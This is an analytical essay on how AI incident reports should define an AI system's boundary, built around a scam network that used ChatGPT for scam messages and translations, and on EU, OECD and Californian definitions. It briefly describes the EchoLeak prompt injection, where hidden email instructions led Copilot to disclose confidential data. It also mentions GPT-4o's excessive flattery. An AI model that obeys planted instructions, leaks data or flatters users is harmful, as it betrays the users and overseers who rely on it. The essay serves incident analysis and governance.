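# Where incident reporting should draw the boundary of an AI system

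## Why one harm can have several boundaries

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority or a public database about harm in which an AI system played a part. The practice is young. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still described "AI incident" as an "emerging term", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on the most capable AI models, require companies to report certain serious events to the authorities. Journalists, researchers and members of the public report other incidents to databases that anyone can search.

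Whoever writes an incident report has to decide what the AI system was. This is often harder than it sounds because many harms involve technologies run by several companies. For example, a model writes a scam message, a messaging app delivers it, and a website takes the victim's money. A chain is the ordered set of technologies, people and organisations through which a harm came about, and each element is a link. The boundary marks which links count as part of the AI system. One chain can have several defensible boundaries because people draw them for different purposes.

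### Operation Wrong Number

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, described a chain of this kind in *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (August 2025). It reported that a criminal scam centre in Cambodia used OpenAI's ChatGPT to write a text message containing a link to a WhatsApp chat. The scammers quickly moved the people who replied onto Telegram, another messaging app, and asked them to like videos on TikTok. They told the targets how much they had supposedly earned already, then made the next task a deposit into a cryptocurrency account. WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI worked together to disrupt the scheme.

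OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), published two months earlier, confirms the route from SMS to WhatsApp to Telegram to cryptocurrency. ChatGPT wrote the opening text, but it does not appear to have written the generic WhatsApp greeting that followed. Most of the accounts' requests were for translation, typically of an incoming message into Chinese and then of the reply into English, Spanish, Swahili or another language. Meta's summary places AI at the start of the scam, while OpenAI's logs show that the scammers also used it later, during conversations with targets on other companies' apps.

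OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the longer report from which that case study comes, gives more detail about the payments. The scammers offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, over 500 times the rate of some sellers, who charge under $10 for a thousand. Some recruits saw a running total of their earnings, and others received a small real payment. In at least one instance, a user had the model invent a group conversation in which several characters discussed their earnings. The scammers then demanded a deposit of up to several hundred dollars, a "handling fee", or a purchase of cryptocurrency to pass on to a designated "merchant". One Telegram message asked for £20 worth of cryptocurrency.

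These accounts are good evidence for the steps but weak evidence for the damage. OpenAI reproduces messages from the text, WhatsApp and Telegram stages. But Meta credits OpenAI for the sequence, so the two accounts are not independent, and each company runs a service used in the sequence it describes. OpenAI infers from refund demands and outside reports that at least some people paid, but neither company gives the number of victims or the total lost.

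Numbered roughly in the order in which the scam unfolded, the links are these:

| No. | Link | Who runs it | What happened there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scam operators | A criminal centre, probably in Cambodia | Devised the scheme, prompted ChatGPT, sent the messages |
| 2 | The language model inside ChatGPT | OpenAI | Turned prompts into text: the opening message, the translations, the invented group chat |
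| 3 | ChatGPT, the service around the model | OpenAI | Took in the operators' requests and returned the text |
| 4 | SMS | Mobile networks, unnamed | Carried the opening message to British phones |
| 5 | WhatsApp | Meta | Hosted the first chat |
| 6 | Telegram | Telegram | Hosted the "mentor" who set tasks and asked for money |
| 7 | TikTok | TikTok | Showed the videos that targets had to like |
| 8 | The cryptocurrency payment | Unnamed services and an unnamed "merchant" | Moved money from the target to the scammers |
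| 9 | The target | The person deceived | Replied, did the tasks and in some cases paid |

The numbering doesn't show that links 2 and 3 recurred whenever an operator needed a translation. Some activity also mentioned BonChat, another messaging app, but OpenAI doesn't describe any step that took place there.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another, more recent Cambodian network whose members used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and to make forged passports and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen. A fake trading screen is used much closer to the point of payment than a cold text message is. Because scammers can use AI at different stages, a boundary that fits one case may misdescribe the next.

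### Model, system, product, platform

Links 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, and official documents often treat them as one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. It collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and closely related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and many of those 43 described a model merely as part of a system.

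Sun and colleagues' working definition of an AI model is a set of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. They define an AI system as one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under the EU AI Act, too, a model needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. Under these definitions, the system prompt (standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's words) belongs to the system and not the model, as does a database from which the system looks things up. Safety filters are harder to classify. Sun and colleagues say in one place that a filter with trained parameters may be part of a model, but elsewhere they class output filters as components of the system.

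A product is whatever a company offers under a name, and its boundaries need not match the technical ones. OpenAI issued a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but a "System Card" from GPT-4 onwards. Google DeepMind kept the title "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though the card describes safety filters that work at the level of the product. A brand name on an incident form is therefore poor evidence of which link the writer meant, since "ChatGPT" can mean link 2, link 3 or both.

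A platform carries other people's content. WhatsApp, Telegram and TikTok are platforms in the Wrong Number chain because they delivered or displayed material that somebody else had made. A platform can also be an AI system, since that term depends on how software produces its output. TikTok, for example, uses its own machine-learning system to choose videos for its users.

A developer builds the model. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, and a user is the person who types the request. In Wrong Number, OpenAI was both the developer of link 2 and the provider of link 3. The operators were users and also deployers, in the broad sense that incident databases use. The target had none of these roles and could read text ChatGPT had written without ever using ChatGPT.

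In other cases, different companies fill these roles, and the choice of boundary can affect who is held responsible. AlienChat was a Chinese chatbot app that ran on another company's language model. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted the app's two developers of producing obscene materials for profit. They had argued that the ability to generate sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court focused on the changes they had made to the system prompt, the safety settings and the interaction design. In effect, the defendants drew the boundary around the model, while the court drew it around the app. Sun and colleagues side with the court, but they claim only that their definitions help organize the evidence in such a case, not that they decide it.

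### When a report is due, what it describes and who pays

Compulsory reports have short deadlines. The EU AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. In that time, a compliance officer needs to establish whether an AI system was involved and whether it led to a kind of harm on the statutory list. For Wrong Number, links 2 and 3 are enough to settle whether there was an AI system, and the officer doesn't have to understand the TikTok task first. A tight boundary suits compulsory reporting because it lets the officer reach an answer before the deadline.

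The contents of the report need a wider boundary. As Meta explains, scammers move people between platforms so that any one service has only a limited view. WhatsApp banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, but it could not follow a target into Telegram. OpenAI could read the prompts but admits that it had little idea of the network's true reach. A report that stops at ChatGPT has the same limited view. To trace how the victim lost the money, an investigator needs all nine links, including those that nobody would call AI.

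Existing report forms differ in scope. The European Commission's template focuses on identifying the product, including its serial or batch number and software version, while the OECD's framework also covers cases in which several systems interacted. Sidhu and colleagues attribute this variation to a lack of consensus about what incident reports are for. A form can be short if it only flags a product for inspection, but it must be longer if it is meant to help others find the cause.

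Deciding who pays for the harm means considering who was at fault, who could have prevented the loss and who has money, which setting a deadline or keeping a record does not require. Liability may stop at link 1, or it may reach a payment service that uses no AI. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition of an AI system, and the EU AI Act later based its own definition on the OECD's. Sun and colleagues see a possible misalignment in this, and they are right to worry, because lawmakers used a definition written to avoid questions of responsibility to assign legal duties.

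Legal action against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, led to different boundaries around the same technology. A settlement in the United States restricted access to the company's database of faceprints but did not restrict the recognition algorithm. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the faceprints as biometric data that remained tied to identifiable people, and the company is not allowed to operate there. Differences in privacy law explain most of this divergence, but the American remedy worked only because the parties could treat the database and the algorithm separately.

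An incident record can cover more than the test for whether a report is due, although there are arguments for using a single boundary. Sidhu and colleagues argue that inconsistent definitions across jurisdictions cause real friction, because a definition fixes obligations and somebody must eventually reconcile the competing versions. But that friction arises between laws that use different definitions for the same purpose, and the record and the test serve different purposes. A company might also fear that a broad record will be used as an admission in court. Stating in the record that listing a link does not assign blame to it would address that fear better than shortening the record.

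### Too narrow and too wide

If the boundary encloses only link 2 and only a failure of the model counts as an incident, Wrong Number does not count. The model translated sentences and wrote job advertisements on request, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it malfunctioned. SB 53 comes close to drawing this boundary. Its "critical safety incidents" are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A fraud that costs people a few hundred dollars each is none of these. That is reasonable for a rule about when to alert the state's emergency office to a possible catastrophe, but it is a defect if compulsory reports are the only source of knowledge about AI and harm. The public knows about Wrong Number because OpenAI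 and Meta chose to publish what they had found.

The OECD's *AI-Driven Scam Gangs Cause $88 Billion in Losses Across Asia-Pacific* (2026), an entry in the organisation's automated monitor of news reports, makes the opposite mistake. The monitor's software labelled a year of scam losses across the region as one AI incident, and its stated reasons were that criminals had used AI systems as tools and that the losses were large. The figure, from a United Nations office, covered what scam gangs had taken from residents of the region by any means. AsiaOne's *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific, UN says* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, describes AI as one of several things the gangs exploit, along with corruption and new sources of revenue.

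The monitor's page carries a notice that its content does not represent the OECD's official views, so the entry is evidence of how a loose rule works, not of OECD policy. If any use of AI in a criminal business makes all of its takings AI harm, then every dollar taken by a fraud gang with a chatbot account counts, and one entry of $88 billion swamps any total that a researcher might build from individual cases. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) suggests a narrower rule, because most of the scams that the company disrupted fitted AI into existing playbooks, chiefly to work faster and at greater scale. OpenAI has an interest in a modest account of its product's role, but it also holds the logs of how the scammers used it.

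The monitor's reasoning doesn't connect the AI to the particular loss. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a child who dials a random number on a phone with an AI assistant and runs up an expensive call. The assistant's behaviour has no direct link to the bill. TikTok's recommendation software is in much the same position in the Wrong Number chain. It would matter if the software had steered people towards the scammers, but neither OpenAI nor Meta reports that it did.

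## Set out every link before deciding which is AI

An investigator who starts by deciding which link is the AI system will usually ask the company behind it for evidence and leave the others until later, when their records may be gone. Investigators should therefore list every link before classifying any of them. The reporting rules in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the AI Act, respond to the same problem. According to the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, information about a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the provider hears of it.

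### How to reconstruct the chain

1. List the events in order, from the first contact to the harm. If a link comes back, as ChatGPT did whenever the Wrong Number scammers needed a translation, give it a new line each time.
2. Name whoever operates each link. Write down the company or person as well as the brand, and put "unknown" where nobody knows.
3. Say what the link received and what it passed on: a message, an instruction, money. If one link sent out a Chinese sentence and the next received an English one, a translator is missing from the list.
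4. Mark the evidence for AI. It is proved if a log or similar record ties the output to a particular system, admitted if the operator says so without releasing the record, and suspected if somebody has only inferred it.
5. Note who holds the logs and when they will delete them.

For Wrong Number, the main lines of the list look like this:

| Event | From and to | Evidence for AI | Who may hold a record |
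|---|---|---|---|
| Opening text | Scammers to target, by SMS | Admitted: OpenAI says that ChatGPT wrote it | OpenAI, mobile networks, the target's phone |
| WhatsApp greeting | Scammers to target | None found: ChatGPT does not appear to have written it | Both phones; Meta for account data |
| Replies and answers | Target to scammers and back, with ChatGPT translating | Admitted | OpenAI, both phones |
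| Likes on videos | Target to TikTok | TikTok uses AI to choose videos, but nobody reports that it mattered here | TikTok |
| Demand for a deposit | Scammers to target, on Telegram | Suspected, unless a matching prompt survives | Telegram, both phones, perhaps OpenAI |
| Deposit | Target to scammers, through unnamed services | None reported | The payment services, the target |

The opening text is marked "admitted" because OpenAI published its findings and some of the messages, but not the full logs. OpenAI's staff could mark the same line "proved", so each mark should include a date and the name of whoever made it.

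Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents drawn largely from news reports, already use a similar approach. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a classification scheme that labels technical details and causes as "known" or "potential". Annotators also record the passage they relied on and their reasons, so that later editors can upgrade or downgrade the label.

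### What the AI link contributed

Once the list shows an AI link, the investigator can ask why it behaved as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a method for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as browsers or payment accounts. The method sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that carries information between the model, the user and the tools. Because these stay the same from one use to the next, a single flaw can cause many incidents of the same kind. In May 2025, a change to its system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

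Contextual factors are features of the particular use, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more permissions than the task needs, or a web page containing hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. In a hypothetical example from Ezell and colleagues, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to see that subscriptions need repeat billing, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling.

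Each group needs different evidence. System prompts, scaffolding logs and update records help reveal system factors, while user prompts, retrieved web pages and information about tools help reveal contextual ones. To find a cognitive error, an investigator needs the model's responses and actions and, ideally, its reasoning trace, the intermediate text it writes before answering. Reasoning traces help with all three groups, though they don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

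Much of this evidence is sensitive, and some is kept only briefly. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an investigation begins. They suggest longer storage from the start for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can spend a user's money.

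EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information shows that the scaffolding failed to filter the instructions and that the attacker could place them in an inbox Copilot could read, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the logs and reasoning traces to determine that, and Microsoft's records of its defences to judge whether the fix was adequate.

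The method fits Wrong Number less well. Ezell and colleagues count compliance with malicious users among the weaknesses of agents, but a request to translate a friendly message about a job may look harmless. Their scheme would include Telegram and the payment service only as context, if at all. The method helps explain the lines about ChatGPT, but the investigator still needs the rest of the list.

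Ezell and colleagues also compare three reporting arrangements by the evidence each can obtain:

| | Public databases | Developers' own reporting channels | Government reporting schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published or volunteered information, without logs | Full logs and system documents | Can compel companies to supply what is relevant |
| Finding causes | Too little information for a case-by-case analysis | Possible, but methods are mostly private and unchecked | Can require sound methods |
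| Comparing companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accountability | Indirect, through public awareness | Weak, because companies have little incentive to share | Possible through duties and penalties |
| Operating in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

The government column describes powers that regulators could use but includes little about results. Ezell and colleagues themselves warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse incidents in depth, and that a confidential investigation does little for public accountability unless some of its findings are released.

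### The faulty part and the unsafe arrangement

Looking for the link that broke is a quick way to read the finished list, and it shows what to repair. It works well for Grok, where one change to one prompt accounts for the behaviour. It works less well for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial individually.

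System safety, an engineering discipline that grew up around accidents in software-controlled systems, starts from such combinations. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of its pioneer, Nancy Leveson, to AI. One of her lessons is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, since parts that all work as intended can still interact to cause harm.

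Dobbe's example is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing its path. Tesla first described a short chain of events in which neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky, so neither braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged the errors of both drivers, but it also found that the car's design allowed the Tesla's driver to disengage for long periods. The control system was also not designed to identify a truck crossing in that way. Investigators searching for a malfunction would miss both conditions.

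Industrial accidents show the same pattern. The 2026 paper *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* finds that few of the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion were random equipment failures, and that most component failures came from inadequate maintenance procedures. It also blames management for not welcoming reports of safety problems. Course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call the belief in one underlying cause "root cause seduction". This belief gives investigators an illusion of control, so they fix only the symptom and the same accident happens again.

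This criticism also applies to the list of events recommended above. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes choosing the events in a chain, and the conditions that connect them, as subjective. A messaging company might start the chain in Wrong Number with the text message, while a payment company might start it with the deposit. Beside the events, the investigator should therefore list the standing conditions that made them possible, where evidence supports them, such as the absence of a check on unusual payments.

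Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) reach a similar position in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, drawing on research on fair algorithms. Their "framing trap" is the failure to model the whole system in which a social standard such as fairness has to hold. They consider software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Its maker may guarantee that certain risk thresholds keep racial disparities below a set level, but judges follow the recommendations only some of the time. If a judge departs from them more often for one group than another, the guarantee may not hold, even though the software is unchanged. Checking the guarantee therefore requires including the judge within the system's boundary.

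One objection is that a boundary including everything explains nothing. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a phone call, which depends on batteries, satellites, network companies, regulators and standards bodies. They concede that including the entire network would eliminate the benefits of abstraction, and suggest drawing the line around at least one technical and one social element. Dobbe would include the conditions that the system's designers have some control over, and examine the surrounding institutions to assign the remaining hazards.

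De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, accept that every analysis must leave something out and ask who decides what to omit. They examined the specification that a Dutch public employment service issued for software to match jobseekers with work. The specification set no standard for the quality of the matches, provided no complaints procedure and did not mention anti-discrimination law. A list of events would miss these omissions because they are not events, but anyone can check for them in the documents.

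The reply is a good argument against treating every item on the list as a cause, but the list is still worth making. Nine links are easy to write down, and the investigator can decide later which matter. Conditions do need a limit, and a workable one is to include only those that an identifiable person or organisation could have changed. In Wrong Number, that would include a payment service's checks on deposits but exclude the general appeal of easy money.

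### What the Code of Practice requires

Companies that sign the final Code commit to documenting and reporting the chain of events that led, directly or indirectly, to a serious incident. They must also report the harm and the people affected, the dates, the model involved, any available evidence of its involvement, and what they have done or plan to do. All of this belongs in the initial report, but the root cause analysis can follow later. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

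A signatory has to meet this duty only to the best of its knowledge, and has to record which required information it does not yet have. Ezell and colleagues quote an earlier draft, which limited the duty to the chain "as far as it is reconstructable". The final version is more useful to an investigator because it requires a written record of what is missing.

The root cause analysis covers only part of the chain. Signatories must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind those outputs, including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. For Wrong Number, this would explain why ChatGPT produced a translation, but not why the target moved to Telegram or why the payment went through. Signatories must also keep a description of how their model fits into AI systems, but only as far as they know it. To learn more, they commit to consulting police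 and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to making it easier for users and downstream companies to report to them.

Signatories keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, but that doesn't cover a prompt the company deleted after 30 days, before it knew about the incident.

### How the reconstruction goes wrong

When a report says only that criminals "used AI", an investigator may be tempted to write in the best-known chatbot. The mistake comes to light when the supposed provider searches its accounts and finds nothing, or when the investigator has to name a provider to apply the law. But leaving the model unnamed makes it harder to group incidents involving the same system, because Ezell and colleagues note that investigators need the exact model and version to do so. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor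 from facts that nobody can recover, for instance because somebody has destroyed the logs. The entry should say which applies to the missing name, since only an unavailable fact is worth asking for again.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident may be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of applications. Errors show up when two companies' accounts differ, as Meta's and OpenAI's did over how long the scammers went on using ChatGPT. Timestamps and anonymised account identifiers let investigators match records from different companies. But searching the logs won't be enough by itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

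**AI inferred from style.** Fluent or oddly uniform prose may come from a language model, but it may equally come from a template or a competent writer. If an investigator marks the AI link as proved for a message like the generic WhatsApp greeting in Wrong Number, any mistake may go unnoticed until somebody asks for the prompt that produced it. By then the supposed link may already have made a report compulsory or added to a count of AI scams. If the investigator marks the link as suspected and quotes the wording, the next reader can judge the inference.

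**Encrypted messages.** WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta can't supply their text. The entry for AI involvement should then be "unknown", though investigators sometimes treat the missing text as evidence that no AI took part. The phones at each end may still hold readable copies. ChatGPT's logs may also hold some, because the scammers pasted in messages from their targets for translation. If a victim later hands over a phone and its messages match those prompts, the entry can change from "unknown" to "proved", whereas an investigator who wrote "no AI" would have to correct the report.

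## Test each link against the legal definitions

The list of events shows which links may involve AI. To apply a statute, an investigator has to decide whether each of these links meets the statute's definition of an AI system, and which neighbouring links belong to the same system. European guidance covers the first decision in detail but barely addresses the second. California and New York regulate the most powerful models and the companies that develop them, so their laws largely don't require either decision.

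### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some level of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. To pursue explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

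The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February, divide the definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically.

Most of the elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers any hardware and software that computes, so even an SMS network meets it. Autonomy requires some independence from human control, but a system can have it even when a person types in every input, provided nobody specifies the exact output. ChatGPT meets this condition when a scammer asks for a translation. Adaptiveness is optional because the Act says a system "may" have it, so a model whose parameters stay fixed after release can still be part of an AI system.

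Objectives are internal to the system, and the Commission distinguishes them from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. In the Wrong Number chain, ChatGPT's objective was something like producing a good translation. The scammers' aim of extracting a deposit was neither the system's objective nor OpenAI's intended purpose, but the definition doesn't require a user's aim to match either one. The definition also doesn't require a physical effect, since influencing a digital space is enough, and a translated message in a chat does that.

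### What "infers" lets in and keeps out

Whether a link meets the definition depends mostly on inference. In everyday computing, a program infers when it works out an output from an input. The Commission reads "infers how to" more widely, chiefly as a requirement that developers used AI techniques to build the system. These techniques are either machine learning, which derives a method from data, or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which reason from facts and rules that experts have encoded, as early programs for medical diagnosis did.

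Two programs can therefore behave identically even though only one is an AI system. Suppose two filters both block a text that promises "guaranteed earnings". One learned from thousands of labelled messages that the phrase is suspicious, while the other has it on a list that an employee typed. Only the first is an AI system. A screenshot of the blocked message won't distinguish them, so the investigator has to ask the operator how it made the filter.

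The Commission leaves out four kinds of software:

- **Basic data processing** follows fixed instructions from people, as when a database finds every customer who bought a product last month.
- **Classical heuristics** are hand-made rules of thumb. The example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions by formula.
- **Simple prediction** covers baselines, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.
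- **Some optimisation software** speeds up or approximates well-established methods. It can fall outside even if it uses machine learning, as with a program that shares out a satellite's bandwidth.

These exclusions rest on different principles. Basic data processing is excluded because nobody used an AI technique at any stage. Optimisation software is excluded even though the Commission concedes that it can infer, and long use is a sign that a system belongs in this group. Simple prediction is excluded because it achieves so little, even where it technically counts as machine learning. The guidelines are also inconsistent about older methods. They list search among the AI techniques but exclude the chess program, which works by search. They call early medical expert systems a prominent example of AI, then mention "non-AI" medical expert systems a few pages later. A company and an authority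 that disagree about whether to report a borderline link could therefore each find a passage to cite.

Meeting the definition doesn't by itself create a duty. While preparing the Act, the EU estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to the European Commission's FAQ. The definition matters for incident reporting because the later tests, on the kind of system and the kind of harm, apply only to links that meet it.

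### Where the system ends

The definition guidelines contain almost nothing about which components belong to an AI system, and the Commission explicitly left out the difference between AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Their account of "machine-based" mentions processors, networking devices, operating systems and applications. This list is better read as a description of what AI systems run on, because treating it as a boundary would make the scammer's laptop part of the system. A passage about a company's virtual assistant suggests a narrower boundary, because the Commission distinguishes the assistant's internal operation from the customer-service workflow around it. But the Commission wrote neither passage to settle where a system ends.

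Three related terms elsewhere in the Act also help. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated into many different products. A general-purpose AI system is built on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A downstream provider is the provider of a system that integrates a model, whether its own or another company's. OpenAI is thus a downstream provider when it integrates its own model into ChatGPT, and it has duties for the model as well as any duties for the system.

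The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative threshold for general-purpose models. The model's training must have taken more than 10^23 computing operations, and it must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because its range of tasks is too narrow. The transcription app around it may still be an AI system, since Article 3(1) doesn't require a general-purpose model.

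When one company supplies a model and another builds an app on it, the supplier normally remains the provider of the model, and the app's maker may be the provider of the system. But if a supplier outside the EU clearly excludes the EU from the model's distribution, a company that still builds the model into a system for the EU market counts as the provider of both.

Retraining can also shift responsibility for the model. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that level. A criminal who lightly retrains a free model to write scam messages would therefore not become the model's provider, but might be the provider of a chatbot built on it. Changing a system prompt, as AlienChat's developers did, involves no training.

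The split between model and system also affects what a remedy covers. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added new disclosures. Sun and colleagues note that these restrictions applied to the service, while the disputed data may already be embedded in the model.

### What turns a model into a system

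According to Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Recitals explain a law's articles and don't create duties themselves, but this is the Act's clearest statement on the subject.

A chat window is the easiest case because a user interface is the recital's example. OpenAI made link 3 an AI system by putting its model behind a text box and offering the result to the public.

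A website that calls a model over the internet is harder to classify. It uses an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. Sun and colleagues' working definition of a system requires an interface that exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment, and an API could be read as meeting that requirement. But Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a *model* on the market. If an API alone were enough, every model that a company offered through one would already be a system, and the recital's distinction between models and systems would disappear. The website must therefore supply the component that makes the model a system, which it does with its input box, the code that passes the text to the model and the display of the answer. The Act doesn't say whether the site's shopping basket, which may have no part in this exchange,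 also belongs to the system.

A messaging bot raises the same problem with a different company's interface. Suppose a program reads incoming WhatsApp messages, sends them to a model and posts the replies, while the user sees only WhatsApp's window. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include AI bots on social networks among the systems that interact directly with people. Under the guidelines, a platform is not a deployer if it merely transmits AI content made by others. These passages support treating the bot as a system and WhatsApp as a separate link, though the passage on platforms concerns who carries duties, not which components make up the system.

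In Wrong Number, by contrast, OpenAI says the operators pasted messages into ChatGPT and sent the translations on themselves. The Commission doesn't count this as direct interaction between the target and an AI system, because another person passes on the output. The Act's rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is AI would therefore have covered the scammers, who already knew they were using AI, but not the target, even though ChatGPT was an AI system in the chain.

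Recital 97 therefore sets a minimum for what must be added to a model to make a system, but does not show when further components stop belonging to that system. The Act does recognise suppliers beyond the system. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the European regulation think tank CERRE, notes that Article 25(4) gives general responsibilities to third parties that supply tools, services or components for high-risk systems, but finds that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles.

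### The OECD's definition and its memorandum

The OECD's members approved its current definition of an AI system in November 2023, and an explanatory memorandum, OECD (2024), followed in March 2024. The wording is close to Article 3(1) because the two texts influenced each other, but they treat autonomy differently. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a closing sentence about how AI systems vary. The EU put both inside the definition, and the Commission treats some autonomy as a necessary condition. This seldom changes the result, since software that can infer an output can usually produce it without step-by-step control.

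Neither definition uses the word "model", so the memorandum has to explain how models relate to systems. The OECD describes a model as a core component of a system and says developers typically build a system by combining one or more models. On this account, link 2 is part of link 3. But Sun and colleagues found five different descriptions of a model in the memorandum. One is an input-output function, which could describe all of ChatGPT as well as its trained core. The OECD acknowledges that interpretations of "model" differ.

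In 2019 the OECD described an AI system as consisting of sensors, operational logic and actuators (the parts that act on the world). It allowed people to serve as sensors or actuators. Sun and colleagues give the example of credit-scoring software whose actuator is the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan. By the same reasoning, the scammer who pasted ChatGPT's reply into Telegram would be part of the AI system. Article 3(1) rules this out, at least on the Commission's reading, because "machine-based" refers to hardware and software, which makes the scammer a user of the system and a separate link.

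### Frontier models in American law

California's SB 53 (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It covers developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). The legislature explained in the law's findings that it concentrated on developers because collective safety would depend in part on how carefully they developed and deployed these models.

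To apply California's SB 53, an investigator needs to know who trained the model and how much computation they used. Whether the model reached the victim through a chat window or a bot doesn't affect whether it is a frontier model. A scam message reveals neither the developer nor the amount of computation, and often only the developer knows the amount. California's computation threshold is also higher than the EU's. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings its heaviest duties for models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would meet that presumption but fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

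SB 53 focuses on models but does not cleanly separate them from systems. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, which is nearly the OECD's definition of an AI *system*. The law's threshold keeps the focus on the trained core, but a developer and the state could still reasonably disagree over whether a safety filter around that core is part of the model.

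Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and a frontier model could help cause a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definition excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Because the test is how much the model contributed, it allows for other links in the chain, but it does not determine which of them form a system with the model.

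New York's RAISE Act also regulates frontier models and their developers. Sidhu and colleagues report that its final version adopts California's definition of a reportable event.

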